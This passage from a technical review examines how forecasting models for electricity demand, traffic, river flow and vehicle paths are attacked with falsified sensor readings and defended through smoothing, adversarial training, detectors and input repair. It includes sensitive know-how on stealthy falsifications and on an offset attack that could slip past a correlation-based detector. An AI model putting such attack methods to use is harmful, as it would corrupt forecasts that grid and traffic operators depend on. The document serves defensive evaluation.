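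*TrajRS* (2026) bases its guarantee for pedestrian forecasts on whether at least half of the forecasts made from noisy inputs fall within a safe distance of the path the person actually takes. This is closer to what a car needs to know, but nobody knows the true path in advance, so this can be checked only on recorded data.

*Position* (2025) argues that smoothing guarantees don't yet make a model secure, and points out that they apply to additive changes. Suppose an adversary delays a data feed by an hour, so that every reading is genuine but an hour old. If demand is rising, the delay may change the readings by far more than the guarantee allows.

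### The cost in clean accuracy

Protection made the river forecaster less accurate on genuine readings, but it made neural forecasters more accurate in several experiments. DeepAR, for example, became more accurate when Yoon and colleagues added random noise to its training data. In Liu and colleagues' traffic test, all three defences reduced the loss on clean data from 0.23 to between 0.15 and 0.18.

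The river forecaster already had the best possible weight, so any change made it worse. A large network may have learned accidental patterns in its training data, and training on noisy or falsified inputs makes those patterns less useful to it. Any improvement comes from correcting this fault, so a forecaster without it loses some accuracy in exchange for protection.

In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes with two models that predict vehicles' paths. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and true paths at German roundabouts. The attack could alter a vehicle's past path by up to 0.25 metres.

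| Model | Smoothing | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 |
| Trajectron++ | Noise in positions | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Trajectron++ | Noise in the vehicle's controls, also used in training | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| ADAPT | Noise in positions | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| ADAPT | Noise in the vehicle's controls | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Smoothing greatly reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack but tripled its error in ordinary traffic. For ADAPT, noise in the positions more than doubled both errors, while noise in the controls slightly reduced both. Noise in positions can produce jagged paths that no car could follow, whereas noise in acceleration produces paths that look more like real driving. An operator therefore has to test the noise on the particular forecaster, with and without an attack.

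### Training against an undetected adversary

Most adversarial training limits how much the adversary can change the inputs. Anand and Pappas argue that a real adversary cares more about avoiding detection, so they train against stealthy attacks of any size. This adversary can be stronger than one with a fixed size limit, because some falsifications can grow very large while barely changing the signal the alarm monitors.

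Anand and Pappas describe the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other responds. The designer fixes the forecaster first, and the adversary then chooses the most harmful undetected attack on it. The designer wants the forecaster with the smallest error under that attack. Nobody can solve this game exactly for a neural network, so Anand and Pappas approximate the solution with adversarial training, using the alarm as the limit in step 2.

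In the electricity test described earlier, Spacetime used the previous 84 hours of readings and had an average error of 6.5 percent before the extra training. Anand and Pappas then trained three versions and divided each version's average error under attack by the size of the attack.

| Limit on attacks | Size of attack | Error under attack (kW) | Error per unit of attack | Added error per unit |
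|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned alarm | 634 | 225 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Fixed limit on the inputs (classical training) | 397 | 154 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Prediction-error alarm | 236 | 108 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

Anand and Pappas conclude from the 0.35 and 0.39 that training with the learned alarm makes the forecaster about 10 percent more robust than classical training. But all three errors include about 46 kilowatts that the forecaster would get wrong even without an attack, and dividing by a larger attack shrinks this part. The advantage disappears in the last column, where this part is subtracted. Anand and Pappas also report no attack on the original forecaster in this test, so the test doesn't show how much any of the training helped.

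They did make that comparison on three other datasets, using the learned alarm.

| Data | Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Error added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | Ordinary | 10.62 | 12.06 | 1.44 |
| River flow | Adversarial | 7.35 | 10.10 | 2.75 |
| San Francisco traffic | Ordinary | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.057 |
| San Francisco traffic | Adversarial | 0.0127 | 0.0655 | 0.053 |
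| US births | Ordinary | 379.1 | 380.3 | 1.2 |
| US births | Adversarial | 366.1 | 367.2 | 1.1 |

After adversarial training, the river-flow forecaster had a lower error under attack, but only because it had become more accurate in general. The attack added nearly twice as much error as before. On the traffic data, the training reduced the attack's effect by about 8 percent but made forecasts from clean inputs about 6 percent worse. The attack on the births data had little effect with or without the training.

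Anand and Pappas attribute the better forecasts on clean inputs in the electricity test to reduced overfitting. They don't report results for a forecaster given the same amount of extra training on genuine data, a comparison that would show whether the false inputs were responsible.

### Instability inside the network

The same paper explains which parts of a forecaster make it sensitive to falsified readings. In a simplified, linear version of Spacetime, a single matrix turns the readings into forecasts. The matrix's largest singular value is the largest forecast shift that a falsification of size 1 can cause.

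Unstable feedback makes an attack's effect grow with the length of the forecast. If the part of the forecaster that reads the history is unstable, the oldest readings can have the largest effect, and a longer history gives the adversary more influence.

In the small test predictors, the error under attack also rose with the length of the history, even though the part that read the history was stable, with factors between 0.87 and 0.93. So a longer history can help an adversary even without that instability. The size of the network's internal state mattered much less. Tripling it from 2 to 6 numbers raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

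Anand and Pappas also tested an attack that needs no access to the forecaster. It relies on the forecaster responding almost linearly to small input changes, a property that also helps Spacetime make accurate forecasts. With the prediction-error alarm in place, this attack produced an average error of 0.26 on the traffic data and 922 on the births data, compared with 0.07 and 380 for attacks that used the model's gradients.

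Keeping a model secret may therefore give little protection. But the gradient attack is a weak comparison, since it barely changed the error of the births forecasts, which was 379 without an attack. The model-free attack also uses the true future values, which a real adversary would have to predict.

### Checking forecasts from shortened inputs

Customers who reach a commercial model such as TimeGPT through an online service can't retrain it, but they could choose a less sensitive model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining on several kinds of task and using only part of the network for each input may each make a model less sensitive. But they compared finished models that differ in many other ways, so the evidence for either feature is limited.

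Customers can also screen the inputs. In *Keep the Lights On*, Ma and colleagues propose a method that relies on these models accepting inputs of different lengths. It splits a window of readings into shorter series, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and runs the model on each. Genuine readings usually produce similar forecasts. A falsification designed for the full window often loses its effect when half of it is missing, so the forecasts differ. The operator uses only genuine data to set how large a difference triggers an alarm.

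Ma and colleagues tested the detector with TimeGPT, TimeLLM and TimesFM on transformer temperatures, electricity demand in northern Illinois, and Romanian electricity consumption. In the main tests, which used a query-only attack, the detector rejected between 0 and 7.2 percent of genuine windows and missed between 0 and 8.7 percent of attacks. The smallest test had only 66 genuine windows, so wrongly rejecting one changed the false rejection rate by 1.5 percentage points.

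They also gave the adversary full access to TimesFM. The strongest attack raised the mean squared error on the Illinois data from 0.18 to 0.67, and the detector missed 1 percent of those attacks. The detector also rejected 3.9 percent of genuine windows, or nearly one false alarm a day for an hourly forecast. In another test, a stricter threshold reduced missed attacks from 8.7 to 2.9 percent but raised false alarms from 1.9 to 5.8 percent.

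The evidence that the detector works is weaker when the adversary knows about it. Ma and colleagues argue that the operator can choose the shorter series at random, so the adversary can't predict them. They tested an attack that changed only 40 percent of the readings, and the detector missed it 1 percent of the time. But this attack wasn't designed to make the forecasts from the shorter series agree. If an adversary added the same offset to every reading, all the shorter series would contain it and the forecasts would probably move together. The detector's main measure, the correlation between forecasts, is unaffected by a shift they share.

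### Repairing rejected inputs

An operator who rejects a window of readings still needs a forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector with a method for repairing the readings. Each of six small models checks one kind of evidence, such as the shape of the forecast or how well the forecaster predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part. Another model combines their results and accepts or rejects the window. The models are trained together on a score that rewards avoided forecast errors and penalises missed attacks, false alarms and delay.

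The system then uses a wavelet transform to split a rejected window into a slow trend and four levels of faster variation. It shrinks the faster variation by an amount based on the most similar past window from the same customer. If no past window is similar enough, it makes no repair and uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

Shi and colleagues tested the system on three electricity datasets against two attacks, one that queries the forecaster and one that generates realistic anomalies. The best version, built around TimeLLM, had F1 scores from 0.92 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect detection. With TimesFM, the score fell as low as 0.78. TimeGPT's own anomaly detector never scored above 0.32. In a comparison of ways to combine the evidence, the best method had a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent and missed 3.8 percent of attacks. An ordinary neural network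 did nearly as well, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent and 5.2 percent of attacks missed.

The repair reduced the squared difference between the attacked and true readings by 35 to 83 percent. It brought TimeLLM's forecasts 39 to 89 percent closer to those from clean data, but TimesFM's only 9 to 45 percent closer. In all six tests, the repaired readings were still further from the true ones than a flat line at the true average would be. They scored 1.58 or worse on a measure where the flat line would score 1.

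Shi and colleagues assume that the adversary knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. Neither of their attacks uses that knowledge, so the detection rates apply to an adversary who isn't trying to evade the defence.

They also tested a language model that looks for attacks in the logs of grid equipment, a source of evidence separate from the readings. It found 14 of 18 simulated attacks and raised five false alerts in 30 days. But it found only two of the four attacks that manipulated measurements to mislead the control centre.

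### Real changes that a trained forecaster ignores

Adversarial training assumes that an attack changes the reading but not the outcome. It pairs each falsified reading with the original outcome, so the forecaster learns to ignore the falsification. A state attack breaks this assumption because it changes the outcome too, as when a factory actually warms the river.

The table shows how the river forecaster with a perfect thermometer changes its Tuesday forecast if Monday's reading rises by 10 degrees. As before, a positive change in error means the forecast is too low.

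| Largest false change in training | Weight b | Change in error after a real push of 10 | Change in error after a false reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.59 | 2.1 | −5.9 |
| 1 degree | 0.30 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

The training has the same effect as lowering the gain. Before the training, the factory's push caused no forecast error. Now it makes the forecast up to 5 degrees too low, although the factory also has to push harder to get a high forecast. Retraining the forecaster on real pushes and their outcomes would bring the weight back to 0.8 and remove the protection.

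A neural network can give different changes different weights. It could ignore small, isolated jumps and follow large or lasting ones, but the dilemma described earlier remains whenever a real change and a false one produce the same readings.

A forecaster can be right to ignore a real change that won't last, as with the paper mill's heaters and the vehicle attacks in the study by Schumann and colleagues. A car could drive the altered paths in that study, but the attack doesn't change the vehicle's later behaviour. Smoothing can help there for the same reason it helps against a false reading.

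The usual robustness tests can fail to show when a forecaster ignores lasting changes. Yoon and colleagues added one false reading, between a tenth and ten times the true value, and gave better scores to forecasters whose later forecasts changed less. Smoothing often improved this score for the largest falsifications. But a forecaster that missed a real tenfold rise in demand would have scored just as well.

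In tests by Shi and colleagues, their repair worked less well under less familiar conditions. When the customer's history came from the same season, it removed 62 percent of the distortion and made the forecast noticeably worse in 2 percent of cases. During rare events, it removed only 29 percent and made the forecast worse in nearly 10 percent of cases. The system also found a close enough past window for only 55 percent of the rejected inputs, compared with 94 percent when the history came from the same season. For the rest, it used the persistence forecast, which would miss a sudden real rise in demand.
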